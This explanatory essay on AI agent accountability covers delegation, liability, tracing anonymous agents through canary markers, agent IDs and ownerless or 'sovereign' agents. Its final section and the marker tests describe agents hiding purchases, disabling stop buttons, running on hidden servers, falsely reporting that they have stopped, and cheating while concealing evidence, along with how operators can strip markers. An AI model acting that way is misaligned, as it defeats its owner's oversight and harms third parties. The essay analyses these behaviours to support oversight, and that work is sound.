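Narrowing the credential gives the publisher less control than it appears to. The survey agent didn't need her authority to send email because it had its own account. Her credential can protect her files and her bank balance, but it can't stop another company's agent from using that company's equipment. The ban would hold only if the survey agent checked the credential and refused to go beyond it. South and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the reliability of the third party becomes a critical point of failure.

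An agent also has to divide its budget among the agents it hires, or all of them have to draw on one account with a single ceiling. Otherwise, their combined spending can exceed the original budget even though no agent has more authority than the one that hired it. If the publisher's agent may spend $20 and lets five others spend up to $20 each, those five can spend $100 together. In the tree of 156 agents, the 125 at the bottom could spend $2,500.

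Expiring or revoking agents' permissions is a way to deal with a task that can no longer be recalled. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes permissions that lapse after a fixed period and can be revoked sooner. Tomašev and colleagues would also automatically cancel credentials along the whole chain if an agent's reputation score suddenly fell or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. Expiry works even if no message gets through. If permissions lasted a day, the 20 or so agents that missed the cancellation would lose their access within a day. But short permissions interrupt long jobs.

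Because the publisher can't monitor the survey agent directly, Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the one it hired and send a signed report back up the chain. The newsletter agent would then rely on the research agent's ability to check others, which an outside body could certify. They also propose that agents delegate only work whose result someone can verify, splitting tasks into smaller pieces until that is possible. This works better for code, which an agent can test, than for a judgement about whether a company is about to fail.

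None of these mechanisms ensures that an authorised agent understands its purpose. Even if every credential in the chain is valid and the data agent keeps to public records, it could read that the shipping line has suspended payments to shareholders, mistake this for a failure to pay debts, and report that the company is insolvent. The publisher would then print a second false story, despite having a perfect record of who asked for what. South and colleagues recommend strict limits on resources partly because language is easy to misread. Such limits reduce the damage a mistaken agent can do, but they don't prevent the mistake. Credentials are also little help if agents work together against their instructions, since each may have permission for its own part.

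*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a design and reports no experiments. Tomašev and colleagues find that common agent protocols lack much of what the design requires. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gives an agent either full use of a tool or none. A2A, which agents use to exchange tasks, accepts a task marked as complete without verifying it. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safe delegation could become a luxury because extra checks take time and money.

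### Should the first person answer for everything?

A simple rule would make the first human principal liable for everything further down the chain. Here that is the publisher, who started the task and stood to benefit from it. The shipping line would still need to trace the task back to her, but it wouldn't have to work out which of four agents dropped the restriction. The rule would also settle in advance that someone is always liable, and it would give people a reason to be careful about which agents they use and whether those agents may delegate to others.

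The main objection is that the publisher couldn't have foreseen what happened. She had expressly forbidden contact with suppliers, and she didn't know the survey company existed. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that it is feasible or reasonable to expect a user to audit agents several steps removed from her own. They also warn against using people as "moral crumple zones", meaning people who absorb the blame for a system they can't meaningfully control.

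In work on government, Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for a failure without having foreseen exactly what a subordinate would do, because some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Subcontractors often lose instructions, so the publisher didn't need to predict the 40 emails to know that her ban might be lost over three handoffs. She could have told her agent not to hire anyone.

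The reply is convincing when the principal knows that her agent delegates and can prevent it. It is less convincing when someone buys a research service and never learns that it passes her request to two other companies. Thompson was also writing about officials with staff and training, and he accepts that an organisation can do far more harm than any individual in it could reasonably answer for. The harm is similarly out of proportion when a $20 request costs a shipping line millions. Gabison and Xian draw on an economic principle that places liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Here that is probably the research firm, because its agent only had to copy one sentence to avoid it.

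Tomašev and colleagues propose a compromise called a liability firebreak. At set points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since the agent can't pay, its owner would have to accept the liability. The publisher would then be liable for her choice of agent and for the limits she set, and the research firm would be liable for the companies it brought in, unless it asked her first.

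This is fairer than making her answer for everything, and it might have prevented the harm, because she would have refused if the research agent had asked to have the company's suppliers questioned. But there would have to be few firebreaks, or she might tire of the requests and approve everything. They would also need to be backed by insurance, since a research firm with no assets could otherwise accept liability for harm it couldn't pay for.

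## Tracing an agent to a responsible person

Liability rules don't help the shipping line if the publisher runs her newsletter under a false name. The company can see the false bankruptcy story, a reply address and an invented editor's name, but none of these identifies her. Scott Shambaugh had the same problem with MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator.

### From a message to a person

The shipping line needs five pieces of information from different parties to trace an email to a person responsible for it.

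| What the line needs | In the newsletter case | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| The interaction | An email with the false story, sent at six on Tuesday | The shipping line |
| The agent instance | The particular running agent that wrote it | The publisher's server and, in part, the model vendor |
| The model account | The customer account that paid for the model | The model vendor |
| The operator | The person who set the agent up | The vendor, host or payment provider, if it checked |
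| The legal person | The publisher or her company | A company register or identity document |

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a model running for a particular user, with its own history, memory and tools. Many customers may use the same model at once, so identifying the model that wrote the story would barely narrow the search for the person responsible.

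The hardest step is linking an interaction with an agent to the model account the agent uses. According to *Who Owns This Agent?*, an internet address leads at best to the company hosting the agent, and an email or social media account may be a throwaway. Timing and vocabulary can show that an agent is at work, but not whose it is. A court can order a model vendor to disclose a customer's name, but someone must first identify the vendor and the approximate session.

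The vendor might be able to search its records for the text of the false story. That is less likely to work for a break-in, because the victim sees network requests that may not appear word for word in anything the model wrote. Services Australia, for example, did not know whose agent had entered the Medicare portal until OpenAI told it by email.

### Putting a marker in the agent's path

The method in *Who Owns This Agent?* relies on agents sending their models what they read. If someone puts a recognisable marker, called a canary, into a message to the agent, the marker should appear in the model vendor's logs beside the customer's account.

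The shipping line would first report the newsletter to an authority, such as a police cybercrime unit, that has registered with the vendors. Victims can't start a search themselves, which limits both the vendors' workload and the scope for abuse. The authority then sends the newsletter a message containing a made-up case number and notes the time. It doesn't know which vendor hosts the model, so it sends the number and the time to every participating vendor. Each vendor searches for the number in sessions active around then. The vendor that finds it can look up the account, then warn the publisher, suspend her service or, where the law allows, give her details to the authority.

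If an agent doesn't accept messages, the authority places the marker on a page it expects the agent to visit, with a trigger that records when the agent reads it. This is fairly easy if the agent checks the same page every hour, and much harder if it keeps choosing new targets.

The vendor needs at least a temporary log of what each customer sent to the model, what the model returned, when, and under which account. The vendor also has to search the log honestly and not tip off the operator. Nobody has to register agents in advance.

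Once an agent has stopped, an investigator can't send it a new marker. A long enough passage that the agent has already read can serve instead, if the vendor still has the log. Shambaugh's written reasons for rejecting Rathbun's code might have worked. But the operator rotated between several companies' models, so an investigator would have had to ask each company, and other people's agents that read the same public page could also have matched.

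An operator who wants to stay hidden can alter messages before they reach the model, and so remove or change a single case number. The authority can instead choose several markers at random from a larger set. These can be details the agent needs for its work, such as file names, or patterns of meaning, such as a caller's way of speaking. The vendor declares a match if it finds enough of the markers. The operator doesn't know which ones to look for, and removing everything suspicious would also remove information the agent needs.

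### How well it works

In the chat tests, an exact string such as a case number identified the right session almost every time when the message was unaltered, with almost no false matches. When a second model rewrote the messages, only about 20% of the strings survived, while patterns of meaning did much better.

| Test | Markers inserted | Markers needed for a match | Found, text unaltered | Found, text altered | False matches |
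|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Almost none |

The random choice of markers makes partial interference ineffective. Suppose there are n possible patterns, the authority uses k of them, the vendor needs m for a match, and the operator manages to remove s patterns from everything the agent reads. If the vendor recognises every pattern that is left, the operator escapes with probability

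P(no match) = Σ C(s, j) × C(n − s, k − j) / C(n, k),

where the sum covers every possible j from k − m + 1 upwards and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The chat tests had 31 patterns, with k = 20 and m = 7. An operator who removed 15 of the 31 would escape about once in 700 attempts. Removing 20 would raise the chance to about 32%, and only removing 25 would guarantee escape.

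In the hacking exercises, a small agent tried to solve 15 practice puzzles. When a program tried to strip out known markers, the agent's successes fell from 23 in 45 attempts to 4, yet markers in file names still got through 77% of the time. Trying to hide therefore made the agent much less useful to its operator and often failed. But the program was another copy of the same small model, and a more capable one might have removed more markers while doing less damage.

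The 1% false-match rate in the chat tests becomes a problem when many sessions are active. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active when the authority sent its message, about 100 would match by chance, alongside the right one. Repeating the exchange with fresh markers would leave about one unrelated session after the second round and probably none after the third. The chance of finding the right session all three times, with altered text, would be 0.97³, or about 91%. These figures assume that the rounds are independent, but an unrelated chat that matched once because the caller was angry and in a hurry may well match again.

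Even for the web test, which produced no false matches in 7,000 pages, the true false-match rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 2,300. For a large vendor, that would mean more than 400 false matches in a million sessions. *Who Owns This Agent?* therefore proposes that the vendor rank the candidates for a person to review, rather than suspend anyone automatically.

The method doesn't work if the operator runs the model on her own computer, because no vendor has a log. It also fails if the vendor doesn't take part. If the operator spreads the work over several accounts, each vendor may have only part of the trail, and combining the parts is still an open problem. The method can fail even when nobody is hiding anything, because many web agents clean up a page before reading it, which can delete a marker that isn't in the visible text.

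The tests also don't show how the method would perform at a real vendor. The chats were synthetic, and the search-speed test used up to 13,000 documents. Search time grew in proportion to the number of documents, so a much bigger search might be feasible, but a vendor would have to try it. The experiments didn't fully test markers left for an agent whose next move is uncertain.

### Identifying the agent in advance

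The authority wouldn't need to plant anything to trace an agent that carried an identifier from the start. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed attaching identifiers to some of an agent's outputs, such as purchases, to link each action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed the idea in more detail in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Their ID contains a string unique to one instance, much as a tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747. It can also contain or link to other information, such as the instance's past incidents and the IDs of any agents it created. Someone could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can help guard against all three kinds of fraud.

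In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates several other agents through different companies and has each make phone calls. The phone company records each agent's ID. When victims complain, the police follow the links from those agents back to the first one and, with a warrant, to its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would mainly save time.

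An agent's ID does not have to include its user's name. The 2025 paper therefore treats "identity binding" as a separate process: verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. Number plates and vehicle registers similarly link cars to people or companies.

In *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents casually wreaking economic havoc*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2024) proposes requiring AI agents that do business online to register. A company in the United States has to register a unique name, an address and a person whom others can sue, but she points out that an agent can do business without any of these. Anyone dealing with an agent would have to verify its registration, as banks already do for companies. She would also consider requiring every agent to disclose a person or business that is legally responsible for it. The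 law would have to define what counts as one agent, since software can be copied and can run in several places at once.

Registration and markers cover different agents. A bank that demands an ID can turn away an unregistered agent even if its model runs on a home computer, where no vendor could trace it. But an agent can send a threatening email without showing an ID, and a marker might still lead to its account. Both methods work better when more parties take part. If only one phone company required IDs, for example, scammers would use another.

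Chan and colleagues recommended limited experiments with IDs and doubted that requiring them for every agent was justified. They would start with the activities in which an agent can do the most damage, such as moving large sums or contacting people. Services might slow down agents without an ID but should still let them in. This is more cautious than Hadfield's plan and probably easier to try, though a scammer could still run an agent without an ID at the slower speed.

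### What exists by late 2026

Most of the parts of these schemes now in ordinary use are older than AI agents, such as model vendors' customer accounts and the OAuth tokens that many websites accept. But Staufer and colleagues found that few agents have a published identifier that websites can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged that identity schemes for agents were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

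NIST's work is still preparatory. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for comments on a possible demonstration project using existing standards. Its questions include how to link an agent's identity to a human's, how to revoke the agent's keys, how to ensure that nobody can later deny having authorised an action, and whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task. A fixed identity would help the shipping line connect this month's false story with last month's.

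The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the description of a talk scheduled for 10 November 2026, still called the demonstration project "planned" (Galluzzo, 2026). The project would begin with agents inside organisations, which have some control over both the agents and the systems they use. The shipping line is most likely to need help with external agents from untrusted sources, which Booth and colleagues leave for possible later work.

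Hadfield's general register is still a proposal, and the marker method is a research prototype. As of late 2026, someone harmed by an anonymous agent therefore depends mostly on earlier methods, which have worked badly, or on the operator coming forward.

### When the name leads nowhere

Even if the vendor names the account holder, it may be a shell company with no staff or money and a sole director in name only. The shipping line can sue the company and win, but won't collect anything, and there may be nobody to switch the agent off. If the company has been dissolved, tracing won't find an owner, and who should take over the agent becomes a legal question.

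The account may also be stolen, in which case the trail leads to a second victim, perhaps someone whose password leaked and who has never heard of the newsletter. Chan and colleagues advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because relying too heavily on IDs could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. The same caution should apply to a marker, which identifies the account an agent used but not the person using that account.

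Even when an agent is traced to the right operator, someone else may have caused the harm. An agent can read a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them. The log still shows the operator's account, and contacting her may be the fastest way to stop the agent, but the police should look for the attacker.

The named person may be real and honest but unable to control the agent. An employee might register an agent in her own name, change jobs and lose her password. The ID would still be valid, and every email would still lead to her. The register's operator could test for this by occasionally asking the named person to pause the agent, and could suspend the registration if the agent kept running.

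An ID would help the shipping line serve the publisher with a lawsuit, but it wouldn't settle whether she is liable. Hadfield expects courts to have great difficulty holding people responsible for everything their agents do, because liability usually depends on what someone could have foreseen. If the publisher told her agent to increase subscriptions and it invented a bankruptcy, she could argue that nothing in its earlier conduct suggested it would. According to Hadfield, legislators who want her to pay anyway need to say so clearly.

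### The privacy objection

Compulsory identification would also expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Suppose a sailor uses an agent to send journalists evidence that her employer's ships are unsafe. If every email could be traced to her, her employer could identify and fire her. In the 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues accept that reduced anonymity can deter whistleblowers, discourage new ideas and endanger people by exposing their private details.

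Chan and colleagues note that even if an agent's ID doesn't include its user's name, the times and details of the agent's activity may identify the user. They add that companies could track an ID from site to site, as they do with cookies. An assistant that ran for years would leave a detailed record of its user's preferences. Services might also rank users and refuse some because of a pattern that has little to do with their conduct.

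The usual reply is that the link to a person doesn't have to be public. The ID could show only that the agent acts for a real person, which might be enough for a website trying to stop one user from posing as thousands. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it under set conditions, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. The marker method also keeps identities private by default, because a vendor looks for an account only after an authority reports harm.

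These arrangements reduce the risk but don't remove it. An intermediary with millions of names would attract hackers, and a government could order it to identify critics. The sailor also needs to know who can ask for her name and on what grounds, which Chan and colleagues leave as an open question. If an allegation of harm were enough, her employer could make one to learn her name. The marker method also reduces privacy, since the vendor has to keep its customers' conversations for a while and search those of thousands of people to find one person.

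The objection is weaker for payments than for speech. Banks already verify their customers, so people would lose little additional privacy if their agents had to carry an ID to move money. Requiring an ID for every email or article would do more harm to people like the sailor, and a determined scammer might use a stolen ID anyway.

The newsletter involves both, because the agent takes subscriptions but harmed the shipping line by publishing a story. One reasonable compromise would let the agent publish under a false name while its payment provider kept the publisher's real name on record. The provider would disclose that name only if the shipping line showed a court that the story was false and had cost it business. The sailor, whose evidence was true, would stay anonymous.

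## Agents without an owner

The shipping line can't trace the agent to an owner if the newsletter publisher's company has dissolved, or if another program set the agent up. The term "ownerless" covers agents whose owner exists but can't be proven, as well as agents that may have no legal owner.

### Four meanings of "ownerless"

An agent's owner may be unknown. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent throughout but stayed anonymous. Such an agent still has an owner, whom a better record or a confession would identify. An owner can also be unknown without hiding. Fagan describes a creator who loses track of an agent that contains nothing to link it to her.

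An agent's owner may be a person who has died or a company that has dissolved. When a person dies, her property, including any rights she had in an agent, normally passes to her heirs. The heirs may not know that the agent exists or have its passwords, in which case it has an owner who can't control it. A dissolved company's property may go to creditors, shareholders or the state, depending on the country. If the company's records are gone, nobody can show that it owned a particular agent, and Fagan would then treat the agent as belonging to nobody.

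An owner may also renounce the agent. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Fagan discusses, warned that people could program an agent to do their bidding, give up ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. An owner who does this still benefits from the agent, so her renunciation is a pretence, though that still has to be proved. If she really stops instructing the agent and gives up its income and passwords, it has no owner.

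Finally, an agent may never have had an owner, because another agent created it without being told to. Cowen thinks nobody owns such an agent, even if everyone can see which agent created it. Fagan thinks property law can fill this gap in ownership.

### What keeps an ownerless agent running

An ownerless agent runs only while its bills are paid, and the simplest way is to pay them in advance. If the publisher bought a year of hosting and model use before she disappeared, the agent can run until either runs out.

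Income can keep it going for much longer. Suppose the newsletter has 40 subscribers at $10 a month, bills of $200 a month and no savings, and loses 5% of its subscribers every month. Its income falls below its bills in the fifteenth month, but by then it has saved about $1,300, which lasts until the 33rd month without anyone having to decide that the newsletter should continue.

Payments can also run without a bank or a bookkeeper. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many independent computers maintain. It could collect subscriptions and forward part of the money to a computing supplier. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) contrasts these contracts, which follow fixed rules, with AI agents, which interpret language and change their plans. A contract could therefore keep funding an ownerless agent even if the agent began to publish false stories.

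*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents that trade, sell analysis and pay for their own computing. It calls the balance between an agent's income and its spending a "digital metabolism". When such an agent runs out of money, anyone can revive it with a small payment. An agent on an ordinary rented server may not be recoverable, because hosting companies eventually delete the files of customers who don't pay.

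An agent without an owner may stop running even if it still has money, because the vendor retires the model, a password expires, or the host acts on a complaint. It may also keep running after it has stopped being useful. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that outlives its owner. It may work well for years, until either the system or the world changes and its decisions start to do harm. By then many people may depend on it, which makes it harder to switch off.

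### Who still holds a key, a budget or a switch?

Agents that use blockchains come closest to having no owner. A cryptocurrency wallet lets an agent pay without a person approving each payment, but the operator can still shut down the server or the model. Promoters of these agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous because it can then earn and spend for itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this claim as a misconception.

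Control over an agent's spending depends largely on who holds the signing key, the secret number that authorises payments from the wallet. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a common arrangement for agents that sign their own transactions, in which the key is split so that the agent's share alone cannot authorise a payment. Whoever holds the rest of the key can block the agent's spending. But if the rest is held by an automatic service that the owner set up before dying, the service may keep approving payments.

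The other arrangement keeps the key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor designed to protect the key even from someone who has taken over the rest of the machine. The person who runs the machine can't copy the key but can still turn the machine off.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an agent that generates its own keys inside the hardware, so nobody, including the person who deployed it, can extract them, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. The agent buys the use of a model from a decentralised network of computers, so no single host can turn it off. The paper calls such an agent "sovereign", but its principal still holds a separate set of owner keys, sets its objective and collects the surplus. If she dies without passing on the owner keys, perhaps nobody can change the agent's objective.

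| Arrangement | Who holds a key | Where the budget comes from | Who has a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with a wallet | Usually the operator as well as the agent | The operator or the agent's income | The operator, host and model vendor |
| Agent with a split key | The agent and at least one other party | The wallet, if the other party agrees | The operator, host and model vendor |
| Agent with a sealed key on one machine | Only the agent | The wallet | Whoever runs the machine |
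| "Sovereign" agent with a living principal | The agent, plus the principal's owner keys | The agent's income | The principal, as far as her keys allow |
| "Sovereign" agent after her death | The agent, and whoever finds the owner keys | The agent's income or a stranger's gift | No single person |

Only the agent in the last row comes close to having no owner in practice. The paper's subtitle presents it as speculation, so it is evidence of what someone might build rather than of what is running now. A fixed smart contract can also lack a key-holder and an off switch, but it isn't an AI agent because it has no model that chooses its next step.

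Even the agent in the last row runs on physical computers that people own, and it would stop if every owner refused to host it. But each owner earns money by hosting it, and if one refuses, the agent just moves to another.

### A company with no members

An agent could also belong to a company that has no people in it. *In the Company of Robots* (Bayern, 2021) describes how to make one from a limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners are called members. A person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program specifies, and then withdraws as its last member. Bayern argues that this works under existing law, however simple or intelligent the program is.

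The agent would then have an owner on paper. The shipping line could sue the company by name and perhaps collect from its bank account, but the company would have nobody who could settle the claim or decide to stop the newsletter. Häusermann's *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, a response from Swiss law, summarises the idea as giving software "de facto legal personhood" in certain American states.

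It is legally uncertain how long such a company can last. The model statute behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. In a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), Bayern says he considers this a default rule that the operating agreement can change.

The text of the statute gives Bayern some support. Fagan points out that its list of grounds for dissolution that an agreement can't vary includes fraud and illegality but not a lack of members. New York allows an LLC to go without members for 180 days or whatever other period its agreement sets. Fagan still considers it uncertain whether a memberless LLC can lawfully continue beyond the grace period, and he thinks the law probably prohibits entities without human managers. Bayern's reading depends on treating an omission as permission. A court could reasonably doubt that legislators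 who wrote a 90-day limit meant to let a company remain without members indefinitely.

LLCs sometimes lose their last member by accident. *Trouble Down on the Farm*, a note by the law firm Farrell Fritz, describes a father who owned an entire company and died without arranging for his children to become members. Under Iowa's default rule, his legal representative had 90 days to designate a new member, who also had to consent. If the publisher had put her agent in such a company, her family would have had the same 90 days to take it over.

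### Fagan's argument for finding an owner

Fagan would rather assign ownerless agents to people. His argument has five steps.

1. Clear ownership is useful. Owners look after their property and pay tax on what it earns, whereas a tax-filing program that nobody can trace could undercut rivals whose owners pay.
2. Every agent goes back to a human creator, however many other agents come in between, because software doesn't appear by itself.
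3. If people can trace an agent to its creator, she should own it by accession. This rule gives the owner of a thing whatever is prominently connected with it, such as the soil that a river gradually adds to her land.
4. If nobody can trace the agent, it should go to whoever takes custody of it first. Lawyers call this first possession.
5. If the agent isn't worth the cost of capturing it, a government or charity should offer a bounty.

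Fagan tests accession on an invented company called Parent, Inc. Parent creates Orphan AI to search a patent database for inventions that could link existing ones, and tells it to generate profit. Orphan AI finds several that nobody has filed to patent. Without Parent's knowledge, it creates a new tool and a company, Orphan, Inc., which sells medical software based on the discoveries and keeps the method secret. Under existing law a program couldn't set up a corporation with no people in charge, so Fagan supposes the law has changed.

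Under the nearest property rule, goods made from two people's contributions go to whoever supplied the more valuable part. Orphan AI did the searching and selling, but it wouldn't exist without Parent, so the rule seems to favour Parent. Fagan admits this doesn't settle the matter. The philosopher David Hume thought a thing's separateness and independence could also count, which would favour Orphan.

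Fagan therefore decides the case on incentives. Parent would spend less on developing Orphan AI if it couldn't keep what the agent produced. He would give Parent all of the output, since only a share would weaken the incentive. A court could also hold Parent strictly liable for harm, even if careful programming wouldn't have prevented it.

This result is sensible when the agent's origin is clear, because the party that takes the profits also answers for the harm. But it also gives Parent a reason to hide its connection to the agent if the likely claims exceed the likely profits.

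In Fagan's proposal, who owns an untraceable agent depends on where its software runs. An agent found on a company's own closed servers probably started there, so he would give it to the company. He wouldn't give an agent running in a public cloud to the cloud provider, because a provider such as Amazon did nothing to attract it and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Anyone could compete to capture that agent, and the first to gain decrypted access to its code would own it.

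He argues that this wouldn't discourage people from creating agents, because nobody plans to lose one by accident. But his own figures show that expecting a loss can deter a creator. An agent worth 100 that costs 91 to build is a good investment if its creator ignores the risk of losing it. If she expects a 10% chance of loss, it is worth only 90 and she won't build it. A company that has lost agents before would take the risk into account. But it could also label its agents, which is probably cheaper than not building them, so the rule might do some good before anyone captures an agent.

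### Can a finder take custody?

First possession works only if someone can take the agent, both legally and in practice. Fagan acknowledges that American law and cloud contracts forbid breaking into accounts, and says that legislators could make an exception for untraceable agents. Somebody would have to confirm beforehand that an agent had no owner. Otherwise a thief could break into a working business and claim it had looked abandoned.

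The practical difficulty is greater. Fagan likes decrypted access as a test because a person either controls the code or doesn't, which is easy to verify. But the code is only one part of an agent. Someone who copied the newsletter agent's code would not get the subscribers' payments or the key to the wallet, and the original could keep publishing alongside her copy. If the key were in sealed hardware, the hardware would be designed to keep it from her. She might be able to switch the agent off, but that wouldn't make her the newsletter's owner.

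An agent is easier to take into custody when it has a body. In *Python Hunting*, Stone and Stone discuss abandoned taxis and delivery robots that continue to operate. Someone can seize a robot's hardware and sell it to help pay a claim, though the proceeds may not cover the damage. They also want lawmakers to consider kill switches and criminal penalties for releasing such machines, which would apply before anyone had to look for them.

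### Would a finder accept the liability?

Fagan wants untraceable agents to go to people who can bear the liabilities and pay the tax. A finder will compare those costs with what she gains. Let V be the agent's future income, B the bounty, C the cost of capture and L the claims she expects to pay. She takes the agent only if

V + B > C + L.

Suppose the newsletter will earn another $5,000, capturing it costs $2,000, and the finder expects to pay $20,000 in claims, mostly over the old bankruptcy story. She would need a bounty of more than $17,000 to take the agent. If the law freed her from old claims and she expected only $1,000 in new ones, she would take it without a bounty. But the shipping line would then get nothing from her, and a dishonest publisher could pretend to lose an agent and have a friend find it, free of debt.

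The fastest finder may also have no money to pay for the agent's mistakes. The law could require her to have insurance before it recognised her as the owner, but this would slow down a process that Fagan recommends partly for its speed. He notes that a finder can sell the agent to someone who values it more, but the buyer may be better at making money from the newsletter and no better able to pay for the agent's mistakes.

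Bounties avoid some of this because Fagan would also pay people who eliminate a malicious agent, and nobody would have to answer for an eliminated agent's future conduct. The payment would have to be smaller than the harm it prevents, and the authority would have to check that the hunter hadn't created the agent herself. Fagan rejects automatic government ownership because the government would own the agent without controlling it and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly. The government could still compete with bounty hunters, and if it succeeded first, nobody would collect the bounty.

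### Making the agent itself answerable

Leibo and colleagues start with agents whose owners cannot be found, such as one that pays its own server costs and does harm years after its owner has died. They consider requiring a human or company to sponsor every agent. But a sponsor can also die or hide behind anonymous companies, so they propose holding some agents themselves legally answerable, as maritime courts do with ships.

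Their proposal doesn't depend on whether an agent is conscious. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can grant or impose separately, so a court could penalise an agent that has no right to vote. Agents might have to register, as Hadfield also proposes, and hold capital or insurance to cover damage. The model for this is the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with, which also capped the owner's liability. A court could take an agent's money or cancel its registration, and other registered agents would then have to refuse to deal with it.

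This would give the shipping line a defendant and perhaps some compensation. Fagan objects that it wouldn't make anything easier to trace. An agent with legal personality could create untraceable agents, have them do its work and secretly collect their earnings. Leibo and colleagues recognise a similar danger, that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as a dishonest director closes one company and opens another to escape its debts. They would discourage this, for instance by requiring a deposit for each new identity and recording which agent created which.

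That could work for an agent that needs registered partners, such as a bank or a model vendor, but it would do little about an agent that never registered and can manage without such partners. The comparison with ships has the same limit, because a ship is valuable and has to enter a harbour, where a court can seize it, while the newsletter agent may have $1,300 and no fixed location.

Dias Ferreira, by contrast, holds that an agent that acts for nobody still has an owner, even if another agent built it, because ownership depends on whom the agent belongs to now, not on who created it. This is hard to accept for the newsletter agent after the publisher's company dissolves. The cloud company keeps the server on and can turn it off, but it doesn't regard the agent as its own, and Fagan would consider the company the owner only if it could easily isolate or delete a malicious agent.

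The claim makes more sense as Dias Ferreira's rule that every agent should have an owner who can shut it down, because an ownerless agent breaks that rule without disproving it. He also requires the shutdown power to be outside the agent's learned software, so that the agent can't bypass it. When an agent has no principal, shutdown may be the only direct control left, so he insists that it must not lapse.

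Legal personality would give the shipping line someone to sue, but it wouldn't by itself let anyone stop the next false story. Someone has to arrange for that power while the agent still has an owner. A cloud company could, for example, give its customers the same pause test that a register might use, and suspend the server if nobody replied. A "sovereign" agent spread over thousands of computers has no single host that could impose this condition, so its creator would have to arrange for a successor to the owner keys before launch.

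## Agents that evade control

An owner who has every access credential can still lose control of an agent that acts to evade her. The publisher could regain control of her unmonitored newsletter by opening her inbox. This may not work if the agent is evading her, because the inbox may contain only what the agent has left for her to see.

### Breaking a limit and hiding it

The newsletter agent may spend up to $200 a month. Suppose it spends $300 on a database of ship movements and lists the purchase in its accounts. It has exceeded its authority, but it has not evaded control, because the publisher can find the payment and ask for a refund.

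If the agent records the $300 as postage, it conceals what it did, which reduces observability. If it acts through a stranger's account, the concealment also reduces attributability, because the trail leads to the stranger.

An agent can resist correction or shutdown openly. The agent might disable its stop button and say so in its next report. The publisher would know what was happening but be unable to change it.

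An agent can also keep running where its owner can't reach it, for instance on a second server rented with subscribers' money. Switching off the first server would not stop the agent. The owner would have to find the second server and persuade the hosting company to shut it down.

Keeping records that the agent can't edit helps its owner detect concealment, and an off switch outside the agent's own software overcomes most resistance to shutdown. Neither measure helps much once the agent is running on computers the owner doesn't control, so the owner has to limit in advance what it can buy and copy.

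### Telling evasion from error

An agent that falsely reports it has stopped may have made a mistake. The newsletter agent, for example, might have cancelled only one of two schedules. The publisher therefore needs evidence about why the report was false.

A model often writes out its reasoning as it works, in what researchers call a chain of thought. If an agent wrote there that the publisher only checks the main mailing list, its action is unlikely to have been an innocent mistake. But a chain of thought can leave out whatever determined the agent's actions, so finding nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the mistake was innocent.

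Comparing runs under different conditions gives better evidence. Suppose the publisher tests 200 copies of the agent and orders them all to stop. She tells 100 of them that she checks both mailing lists and the other 100 that she checks only one. If copies keep sending only because they overlook a schedule, about the same number should do so in each group. If 4 copies in the first group keep sending and 30 in the second do, their behaviour depends on what she told them she checks, which is hard to explain as carelessness.

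METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has proposed questions for investigating real incidents. According to The Decoder, they include whether the agent actively tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. An outsider needs the developer's records to answer most of these questions.

### Why an assigned task can lead to evasion

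An agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped even if it has no wish to survive, because stopping would keep it from finishing its task. If it must publish by six, a shutdown or a two-hour correction at five would make it miss the deadline. Many different goals give an agent this reason to avoid interference. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence.

Hiding can be useful in the same way. Take an agent with an impossible task, where honest work scores 0. It could cheat, and the cheat would produce an acceptable answer with probability p. A checker notices the cheating with probability q and gives no credit if it does. The expected score is then

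p × (1 − q).

If p is 0.5 and q is 0.8, cheating scores 0.1 on average. If the agent also hides the evidence, lowering q to 0.2, the average rises to 0.4. The task alone therefore gives the agent a reason to deceive people. A tester could remove this incentive by giving 0.5 for an honest report that the task can't be done. But she would have to know which tasks are impossible, or agents would learn to give up on the hard ones.

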